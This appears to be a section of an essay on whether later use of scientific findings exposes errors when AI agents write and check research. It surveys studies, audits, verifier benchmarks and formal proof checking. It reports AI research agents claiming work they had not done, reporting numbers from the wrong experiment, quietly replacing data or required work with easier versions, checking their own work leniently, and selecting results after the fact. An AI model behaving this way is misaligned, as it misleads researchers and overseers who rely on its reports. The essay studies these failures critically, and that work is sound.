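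| Peeking at test data | Put wrong labels in the test data, so that honest methods cannot score much above 70 or 80 percent | Neither system peeked, but both sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own |
| Reporting only the better measure | Offer two equally valid measures that disagree | No sign of deliberate selection, but the choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions |
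| Selecting results after the fact | Swap the test scores of five candidate projects | Both systems shifted towards candidates with high test scores |

In the peeking test, The AI Scientist reported 100 percent accuracy in three of its 20 runs, which should have been impossible with the data it was given. In those runs, it had replaced the data or used only a sample of it. The resulting papers did not always disclose this, so another agent could mistake a perfect score on easier data for a result on the original task.

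The evidence of selection was strongest for The AI Scientist. When one candidate had the best training, validation and test scores, the system picked it 82 percent of the time. When Luo and colleagues reversed only the order of the test scores, the system picked that candidate 31.5 percent of the time. In 49 percent of trials, it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which it had never picked before the reversal.

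This kind of selection can mislead whoever builds on the result. Suppose a system tests 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70 percent, on the same 500 questions. Chance gives each score a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be almost 74 percent on average. An agent that adopts the best-scoring method and tests it on the same 500 questions will probably get a similar score, because the method will repeat most of its lucky answers. Use will seem to have confirmed the finding, and only a test on new questions would show that the improvement was not real.

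Luo and colleagues also asked a separate AI model to detect the four practices. They had to insert examples of some practices into the projects by hand. When the model saw only the finished paper, it flagged 47 percent of the faulty projects and 44 percent of the sound ones, so its warnings were practically worthless. When it also saw the code and the system's activity logs, it flagged 78 percent of the faulty projects and 30 percent of the sound ones, so a warning multiplied the odds of a fault by about 2.6. An agent that retrieves a paper without its code and logs would therefore have difficulty tracing a failure.

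### Follow-up papers on open problems

Both systems in that study relied on models that are now old. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine more recent agents on a task close to what the argument means by "use". The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a direction to pursue, and a list of conditions for a good follow-up. It then had to run the experiments and write the paper. The agents had no time limit, and the team restarted each one up to five times to review and improve its work.

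None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common defects, which often occurred together, were:

- a mismatch between the paper and the code (90 papers)
- numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85)
- claims of work that the agent had not done (68)

A paper failed if it broke even one integrity condition, so the 114 that failed include papers with one defect as well as papers with many. But 104 would still have failed if papers had needed to meet only 90 percent of the conditions.

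GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, Claude-Opus-5.5 on four, and the earlier Claude-Opus-5 on none. These defects may therefore become much rarer as models improve. On scientific quality, however, even GPT-6-Astra produced no paper that met all of the scientist's conditions for success.

The team also read the records of 64 randomly chosen attempts to see what had gone wrong, and found three habits that bear on premises 2 and 3. In 58 attempts, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognized that it had not met a requirement but only documented the shortfall or settled for a poor solution. In 21, it replaced the required work with something easier, such as fewer experiments or a simpler comparison.

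An agent that switches to an easier task can avoid the failure that would have exposed a false finding. Documenting a shortfall is less harmful. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method missed its main target and, on three materials, did worse than the existing method it had to beat. It stopped trying to improve the method and wrote the paper around these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a weakness because the agent had not done what the scientist wanted. But an honest account of the failure is useful to anyone considering the same approach, and many human laboratories never publish such accounts.

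In a small example of shared error, Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and this program took its list of experiments from the first. The checker therefore reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews.

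In at least half of the 135 papers, agents also failed to meet the requirements for reproducing the baseline, the step most likely to reveal a false finding. The original papers had no planted errors, so the study does not measure how often agents would have noticed one. But an agent that has not reproduced the original result has little basis for deciding whether that result or its own code caused a later failure.

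### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Lee and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra to grade all the papers, including its own. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had another company's model grade a sample of 30. That model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore probably isn't due to GPT-6-Astra favouring its own work, but the figure of 114 depends on how strict the grader was.

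The second team also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Among the numbers that lacked proper support, about four in five appeared somewhere in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper claimed.

Misattributed numbers are hard to catch through use. They are usually plausible because a real experiment produced them, so an agent that relies on one may get a slightly disappointing result rather than an obvious failure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a simple automatic check, searching the files for the reported value, would accept 87 to 95 percent of misattributed numbers. However, the correct value may still be in the files, and if the agent's records are public, someone who suspects an error can often find out what happened. The committee investigating Schön could not do this because he had deleted his data.

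Selective reporting has also persisted in newer agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and barely mentioned the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researcher removed the effect of selections the task did not allow.

### A disease that does not exist

False claims can also pass between AI systems and people. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and described it in fake preprints. They made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's university did not exist, and a professor thanked in the acknowledgements worked at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. The name was also a clue because doctors use "mania"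 only for psychiatric conditions.

Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT might suggest bixonimania to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India also cited the preprints as genuine sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light.

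The episode shows that an absurd claim can get into both a journal and chatbots' answers, but one invented disease isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. It is also unclear whether the claim reached the *Cureus* paper through a chatbot or directly from the preprints.

Neither a chatbot's diagnosis nor a citation in a paper was likely to expose the error. Eyes sore from a day at a screen usually recover whatever the diagnosis, and a paper can cite an imaginary disease without any experiment going wrong. A laboratory that tried to find patients with bixonimania or measure its effects would have been much more likely to discover the problem.

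### Repetition that looks like confirmation

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that a claim repeated in a chatbot's answer, an AI-written review and several AI-generated papers often lacks independent support, though readers may think it has it. If agents built on the same model handle the hypothesis, the experiment, the analysis and the check, the check may share an error made at the start and so miss it. Jeannot calls replication by such agents an echo. He bases this argument on how the systems work and does not measure how often the problem occurs.

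Suppose that each of the two checkers in the earlier example approves every true claim and 20 percent of false ones. The first approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 5. If the checkers are independent, the second approval multiplies them by 5 again, for a total of 25. But if the second checker repeats 80 percent of the first one's misses and judges the rest independently, it will approve 84 percent of the false claims that the first approved. Its approval then multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, for a total of about 6. A reader who assumes the checkers are independent will therefore overestimate the strength of the evidence about fourfold.

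It is uncertain how much AI systems overlap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that language models can recognize and prefer their own text. They also cite a 2026 study in which reviewers based on a different model caught errors that a same-model reviewer missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. Using a weaker model just because it is different could therefore make checking worse.

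Human scientists' errors are more correlated than Jeannot suggests. Jeannot contrasts human scientists with AI agents, saying that differences in equipment, training and incentives leave the humans' errors largely uncorrelated. But hundreds of laboratories worked on the same mislabelled cells, and a whole field cited the same four papers on amyloid in muscle. Shared errors existed before AI, though AI may make them more common by putting the same few models in many laboratories.

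*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) is about errors that AI agents inherit from the literature. One example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control is a limited supply that people use up. Many published experiments supported it before a large replication in 2016 found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose new treatments based on the idea and cite many papers in support. An expert would notice the error in one such proposal, but might not have time to read thousands.

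Chauhan tries to quantify the risk by comparing how often a literature reports that its hypotheses succeeded with how often they did. For psychology, the estimates are 92 and 36 percent, a gap of 56 percentage points. Chauhan then supposes that retrieval, writing and automated review exaggerate the positive evidence by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of about 2.18.

Chauhan assumed these factors, basing them loosely on research about related biases, and did not measure them in a working agent. Multiplying the gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which cannot be a difference between two probabilities, so Chauhan treats the result as an index. The calculation shows how modest biases in the same direction can compound, but it does not show that AI doubles the bias in the literature.

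There is better evidence that language models broaden claims when they summarize research. In a 2025 study that Chauhan cites, models overgeneralized scientific claims in 26 to 73 percent of their summaries, and were nearly five times as likely as human summarizers to do so. If one agent summarizes a result in mice as a result in mammals, the next may look for evidence of a claim that nobody has tested.

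### Flawed results in training data

A new model's training data may include papers that earlier models wrote. Jeannot argues that a flawed result can then shape the next generation's hypotheses and experiments, so that research drifts from reality without any single step appearing to cause it. Chauhan adds that the process could repeat, with failed replications and caveats becoming rarer in each round.

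In *The Human Guarantee*, early-career geoscientists Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that "citation does not constitute replication" and that AI could spread errors faster if agents reuse unreliable material in reviews or developers use it for training. They separate this concern from the experimental evidence. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeatedly training models on generated data can make them worse, but only under particular conditions. That result concerns model performance and doesn't show how far a specific false finding would spread through later research.

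Developers could also leave retracted papers out of the training data, or include failed replications alongside the original findings. Chauhan proposes databases of null results for this purpose and wants developers to disclose what data they trained their models on. But developers can only remove errors that someone has already found, and the failures that companies and laboratories keep private would still be missing.

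### Where agents improve on each other's work

The best evidence for correction through use comes from tasks with an external check on whether the agents succeeded. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, gave agents a shared preprint server where they could post reports and read earlier ones. The agents looked for better ways to get a language model to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers. Agents with access to their own earlier reports raised accuracy by 11.4 percent relative to the starting point, more than agents without access did. When several groups of agents shared their reports, the gain was 13.7 percent.

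In this setting a worthless method is unlikely to last, even if a report confidently recommends it, because the next agent tries it and the answer key determines the score. This satisfies premise 2 much as BASF's need for ammonia did.

Even with an answer key, some of the gain may be luck if agents choose the method that does best on the same 500 problems, as in the earlier example. The best method also improved performance on benchmarks in other fields, by an average of 3.3 percent. That smaller gain is better evidence that the agents had found a real improvement, although it may be smaller partly because those benchmarks left less room for one.

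Giving an agent more chances to review its own work seems to help less. In *Into the Unknown*, agents could return to their papers up to five times but decided for themselves when the work was complete. For any given agent, longer runs were no more likely to satisfy the conditions. This isn't a controlled comparison with *AgentRxiv*, because writing a physics paper is much harder than improving a test score. But the result suggests that working longer doesn't make up for the lack of a reliable sign of failure.

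AI systems can also discover that something people told them is false. Jeannot describes how, in May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a family of counterexamples using methods from another branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. Although a conjecture is not a published finding, mathematicians had failed to refute this one for decades, and others can check a counterexample without trusting the system that found it.

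### When AI use exposes errors

AI systems that build on a finding are most likely to expose an error in it when their work depends on the finding and something outside their control, such as an answer key or a physical experiment, determines whether the work succeeds. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, whichever system wrote it. But as Zaccagnino and colleagues point out, someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the claim people care about.

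The outside measure must also differ from the one that produced the original result. A second agent using the same test questions can get the same lucky result as the first, which a new set of questions would probably reveal. Zaccagnino and colleagues give an example from seismology, where AI models are now widely used to detect when seismic waves arrive at a measuring station. Assuming that such a model "just works" can hide false detections and missed arrivals. Researchers can catch these errors by checking whether the arrival times at different stations are consistent with a single earthquake, whereas rerunning the model on the same recording would only reproduce them.

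AI agents are likely to compound errors when they mainly cite, summarize or approve each other's claims. A false claim then causes no failure, and each repetition gives it another apparent source. The danger is greater if the agents use the same model, if they can change the task when it becomes difficult, or if they see only the finished papers. Under those conditions, even a large amount of later work is weak evidence of whether the original finding was true.

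Agents that run real experiments but interpret the results themselves fall between these cases. For them, whether premise 3 holds depends largely on whether they reproduce the earlier result before changing anything. If the original code no longer gives the published number, the agent has a specific reason to doubt the finding. If it does, a later failure is more likely to come from something the agent added, although an error in the original data or test could still affect both results. Reproducing a result is much easier for an agent with the code and data than it was for Bosch, who had to send for Ostwald's apparatus. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had the code, the data and written instructions, but often still didn't reproduce the earlier result properly.

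## Whether checking can keep pace with AI-generated results

Even if every attempt to build on a finding tested it well, someone would still have to try. AI systems can write papers faster than other researchers can build on them, which makes premise 1 of the argument from use harder to defend even where the other premises hold. But the same systems can read papers and rerun code, so they might make it easy to check findings that nobody uses.

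### Output and use

A simple model illustrates how checking comes under strain. Let λ be the number of results published in a month, μ the number that later work builds on, and *s* the probability that building on a false result reveals the error. If researchers choose which results to build on at random and never choose the same one twice, their work exposes a share μ*s*/λ of the false results.

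With 100 results a month, 50 of them built on, and *s* at 0.5, that share is 25 percent. If AI raises output to 1,000 results a month and people build on 100 of them, the share falls to 5 percent, even though people are building on twice as many results as before. If a fifth of results are false in both cases, the number of false results that go unexposed rises from 15 a month to 190.

Researchers try to build on results that matter rather than picking at random, and errors in those results do the most harm. Assume that important results are false as often as others, that the 50 most important of 100 results account for 90 percent of the harm that errors could do, and that the 100 most important of 1,000 account for 60 percent.

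| | 100 results, 50 built on | 1,000 results, 100 built on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false results exposed | 25% | 5% |
| Share of potential harm exposed, random use | 25% | 5% |
| Share of potential harm exposed, use of the most important results | 45% | 30% |

Well-directed use therefore holds up much better than random use when output grows. This is the best defense of the argument from use against the growing number of papers, but it requires people to know which results are important before they build on them. If only half of the 100 choices land in the top tenth, the 30 percent drops to about 16 percent. Choosing well also becomes harder as the number of papers grows, particularly if researchers in large fields stick to papers that are already famous.

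AI agents may also build on earlier results. If they raised μ to 500 and *s* stayed at 0.5, the share of false results exposed would return to 25 percent. If an agent's work revealed an error only one time in ten, the share would be 5 percent again, even with five times as much building.

### Signs of a gap

Nobody has measured λ and μ for a whole field, but there is evidence that output is growing quickly. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. That is growth of about 45 percent a year. Much of it must reflect the subject's popularity, since the rise began before chatbots could help write papers.

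In astronomy, a September 2026 analysis estimated that more than half of recent papers were written with help from a language model, and that very few of them disclosed it. The analysis looked for words that have become suspiciously common, and its authors admit that the estimate depends on a guess about how common those words would be today without language models. Help with wording also doesn't mean that a paper's science came from AI, or that its author would have written fewer papers without it. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the blogger telescoper (2026), who edits an astrophysics journal, is less worried about competent scientists who use AI to save time than about people who use it to produce plausible but flawed articles very quickly. These people account for much of the increase in submissions to that journal.

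Aiken et al. (2026) cite a survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI in their work in 2025, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Only 27 percent thought they had adequate training.

A single project can now produce as much as a small field. Between January and April 2026, a project run by the economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott generated 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, as they describe in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). They could not afford to have skilled people review every paper, so they did not know how good the papers were. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems on one day and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours. Hardly anyone could have built on the three papers in that time, so later research that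 used their results played little or no part in the correction.

The best evidence about testing comes from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. They also wanted better ways to verify what AI produces. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

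The survey suggests that many scientists already have more ideas than they can test, so an outsider's result has to compete with their own ideas for laboratory time. A quarter of the respondents reported the opposite, and the answers are scientists' impressions of their own work. The survey also doesn't measure the gap between λ and μ, because a hypothesis waiting for a test is not a published finding and misleads nobody. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell and develop AI, ran the study with researchers at MIT, though a growing backlog is not a flattering result for the companies.

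Checking is most constrained where testing requires physical work. Hall reports from the same study, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI has helped less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do very well. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders and policymakers.

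Scientists seem to question AI output only some of the time. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for clarification, a check or a revision. They did so more often when the original request called for more expertise. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, which the messages would not show.

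### Reading papers for errors

If AI makes checking papers as easy as it makes writing them, it may not matter much that few of the results get used. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wanted to know whether AI could review their 1,000 papers. They first wrote a codebook of the errors a policy evaluation can contain, then gave AI "verifiers" papers that each had one known error. They measured recall, the share of errors that a verifier finds.

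About eighteen months before the study, the first reasoning models found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83 percent, and in July one model, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99 percent. The lowest price for finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. This is a serious limitation for AI-written papers, because the ones Lee and colleagues examined often had several defects. The verifiers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers a human could safely skip. The benchmark counts only the kinds of error listed in the codebook.

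Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A verifier that objected to every sentence would have perfect recall but be useless, so one also needs to know its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the warnings of an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. Their precision results therefore don't apply to the model that reached 99 percent recall.

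The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many papers are sound. If 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, a verifier with 99 percent recall will flag 99 of them. If it also flags a tenth of the sound papers, it will raise 90 false alarms, and just over half of its warnings will be right. Such a verifier could still be very useful, because judging all 189 warnings at half an hour each would take about 95 hours, while reading all 1,000 papers at five hours each would take 5,000.

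Other tests have given much worse results. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four current models to review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5 percent of articles and another for all of them. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the models found between 17 and 60.5 percent of the flaws.

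The two studies' results may differ because the tasks were different. The verifiers in Zurich looked for listed types of error in one kind of economics paper, while Hamroun's models wrote ordinary peer reviews across medicine and the life sciences. A reviewer can make many reasonable complaints and never mention the flaw that invalidates the result. Hamroun treats a harsh review of a published article as a sign of low specificity, meaning the model objects to sound work. That is only partly fair, since plenty of articles in leading journals deserve major revision. But a model that recommends revision or rejection for every article doesn't help an editor choose between them.

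*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker, based on the older model GPT-5, that searched 2,500 machine learning papers for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and invalid derivations. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, of which 54 percent were mathematical, and 83.2 percent of its reports were correct. 程 adds that it missed about four in ten real mistakes. These figures imply about 3.9 correct reports and 6.5 real mistakes per paper. Most of these mistakes must be small, because only 30.8 percent of the papers from one major conference, and 23.8 percent from another, had a mistake that might change how a reader interprets the results. The headline of 程's article, that 99.2 percent of top papers have problems, is true only if a single mistyped equation counts as a problem.

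### Rerunning the code

Running a paper's code can reveal errors that aren't apparent from the text. In July 2026 an American company used AI agents to audit all 168 papers chosen for talks at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). By one account, 92 of the papers made at least five claims that the agents could test. The agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80 percent in only eight.

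程 overstates the problem by describing the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce. Some failures occurred because a file was missing or a software library had changed. Four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments, whether or not the results were right. Other failures did reveal errors. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31 percent. Another paper included a table about the reliability of an AI judge that appeared nowhere in its code.

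A public challenge, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), invited anyone to pick a paper from the conference, set a coding agent to work on it, and publish a log of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge checked the logs. According to Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people took part and covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. The cancer biology project took about seven years to repeat 50 experiments. The comparison favors the agents because the biology experiments involved physical work such as raising mice, but it shows how much faster checking can be when an experiment consists of code.

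The results are harder to interpret. The judge verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers, but this is a weak test because each paper had about 16 claims. It found that 266 papers, or 12 percent, were fully reproduced, and that 23 percent had at least one false or contested claim. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results, even though computational work has low task uncertainty. Teams often lacked the original materials or ran smaller versions of the experiments. The judge was also an AI system, and its errors could affect all these figures.

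Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues cite CORE-Bench Hard, a standard benchmark for rerunning scientific code, as a test on which AI agents' accuracy has reached its ceiling. They argue that researchers should keep using such tests to study other questions, including whether agents take shortcuts and whether they succeed consistently. An agent could take a shortcut by copying the published number from a file, which would not reproduce the result.

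A proposal in the essay series *The Launch Sequence*, published by the think tank IFP, would have AI agents reproduce every computational paper at the moment of publication, starting with a $10 million pilot. Later researchers would then know which results the authors' own code could produce, but not which were true, because a program with a bug produces the same wrong number every time. In *Evidence Under Scrutiny*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues report that independent researchers can verify 85 percent of published findings in economics and political science, yet one in four studies contains a coding error that nobody had noticed. One in four significant results disappears when researchers make different but reasonable choices in the analysis.

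### The dispute over astrophysics

In November 2026 a widely shared post on X announced that a project using the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of the reported errors were the AI's own mistakes.

Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, first points out that few papers were checked thoroughly. The audit of 50,000 papers looked for signs of plagiarism, retracted work and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 major errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, including the 200 most cited. That is about 1.3 per paper, a surprisingly high rate for some of the most closely read work in the field.

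Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, then looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a 2015 paper that simulated how the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy depends on its mass. Astronomers estimate that amount from the galaxy's light, and different calibrations give different values. The AI objected that the simulations agreed with observations only because the paper mixed calibrations. Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that they matched, but that the paper had evidence for the claim and had made no error. The AI's proposed correction also relied heavily on a single calibration, which specialists avoid because they know how uncertain each one is. Torrey had little reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written another that criticized its claim.

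Durrett's criticism shows that the list contains mistakes, but it covers only a few claims, chosen because one astrophysicist knew the papers, so it can't show how many mistakes there are. Specialists could estimate the share of real errors by judging a random sample of the 872 claims. A sample of fifty would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Until someone does that, 872 is only the number of suspected errors.

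AI can do at least some of the physics. In a test discussed by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, GPT-6-Astra correctly answered 98 percent of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each. The examiners first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes. But each of those problems had a definite answer. Whether a simulation matches observations well enough is partly a matter of judgement, and a reader has to know which shortcuts the field accepts and why.

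Durrett complains that the project has made people spend time correcting AI's errors, when the aim was the reverse. At an hour per claim, one specialist would need about 22 working weeks to check the list. Checks that take little effort to run can therefore create a new backlog of warnings to review.

### Checks by mathematicians

Mathematicians have had a better experience, mainly because they can judge a warning quickly. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported a mistake in five, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former student, who had noticed the same gap in the proof a few months earlier. That theorem still seems to be true, but the AI found counterexamples to the theorems in some of the other papers.

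Five correct warnings out of five is encouraging but not very informative. A checker whose warnings are right only 55 percent of the time would get all five right about once in twenty attempts. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. More importantly, if someone shows why a lemma fails when *n* = 2, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, while checking every proof in the paper could take weeks.

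In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger describes how he and colleagues asked the model GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from recent papers and look for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded its severity.

| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
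| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Gap in the literal wording, intention clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure is only two papers, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about eight. Chance would produce two or fewer only about 1 percent of the time, so the fall is probably real. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because authors now check their papers with AI and fix the errors it finds before posting. He also considers a less welcome explanation, that some of the newer papers are partly AI-generated and models have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments.

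Even if the first explanation is correct, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Authors who check their drafts with one of these models remove the errors that such models can find. A similar model checking the published paper will then find few errors, even if many others remain, because similar models tend to miss the same ones. This also limits the value of a second AI checker.

### Errors that need a new experiment

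An audit examines what the researchers wrote down or stored. It can find contradictions within the paper, or between the paper and its code and data, but many of the errors in this subject's history left no such contradictions.

| Error | What reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step in an argument | Reading the paper | Castillo-Ramirez's 2023 proof |
| Paper misdescribes what the researchers did | Comparing it with the code or released files | 0.77 percent of parameters reported, 6.31 percent trained |
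| Result depends on one choice of analysis | Reanalysing the data | One in four significant results in economics and political science |
| Result due to chance | Collecting new data | Candidate genes for depression |
| Wrong material | Testing the material | MDA-MB-435 cells |
| Wrong explanation of a real effect | A new experiment | Ostwald's ammonia |

Ostwald's paper would probably have passed an audit, because his account was consistent. A good AI reviewer might have asked whether the iron contained nitrogen, but only an experiment like Bosch's could answer that. An audit can still find some errors in the materials used if outside knowledge contradicts the paper. Sholto David, for example, found signs of misidentified cells in published images because he knew which proteins the real cells could not make.

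Adding audits to the earlier model shows that their benefit depends heavily on how many errors are visible in the paper, code or data. Let *v* be the share of false results with visible errors, and *r* the share of those that an audit of every paper catches. If use is as likely to expose the errors that the audit misses as any others, the total share exposed is *vr* + (1 − *vr*)μ*s*/λ. With 1,000 results a month, 100 of them built on and *r* at 0.9, audits raise the share exposed from 5 percent to 48 percent if half of the errors are visible. If only a tenth are visible, as might be the case in cell biology, audits raise it to 14 percent.

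Cheap audits also weaken the case for leaving unused findings alone. Checking a finding is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*, a condition that an expensive replication of an obscure finding will rarely meet but a $5 audit easily meets. If a finding has a one-in-twenty chance of being used and a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the audit is worthwhile whenever an error would cost users more than $500. But if the audit flags a quarter of all papers and a specialist charges $100 to judge each warning, the total cost is $30 per paper and the threshold rises to $3,000. Auditing every paper could still make sense, while laboratory replication would have to remain selective.

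AI can also help people who use a finding expose an error in it. The August *Nature* article *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports such discoveries, and 程 retells one of them. Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using AI to predict the boiling points of molecules and found that the predictions disagreed with a 75-year-old database. He first suspected his model, but when he traced the numbers back to the original literature, he found that the AI's predictions were right. Further checks with AI turned up an error in a boiling point that chemists had accepted as authoritative for about a century.

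This is an example of premise 3, since a disagreement during ordinary research led a user back to the source of the error. But it is also evidence that correction through use worked poorly before AI, because chemists had been passing on the wrong values for generations. Pios needed two things that most users lack: an independent prediction precise enough to conflict with the database, and the patience to look up the original measurements.

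### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof that a program has checked is secure even if nobody ever builds on it. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof explicitly enough for a program to check every step. Epoch AI, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses Lean because checking proofs written in ordinary language takes people a great deal of work. With Lean, checking more proofs doesn't require more readers, and the ratio of μ to λ doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

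Castillo-Ramirez notes that an AI review that finds nothing wrong with a paper is far weaker evidence than a Lean certificate, because the model may have missed something. But Castillo-Ramirez also thinks that translating every paper into Lean would be slow and expensive, and that most papers don't need it.

People still have to check the formal statement itself. If someone translates a conjecture about positive whole numbers and accidentally includes zero, an AI system could refute it with a trivial case that has no bearing on the original question. Of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's collection, 50 were already available in Lean from a Google project, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Its staff reviewed those translations and found no errors, but warn that they are not Lean experts and that some errors may remain. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a careful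 reader can compare it with the original problem even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.
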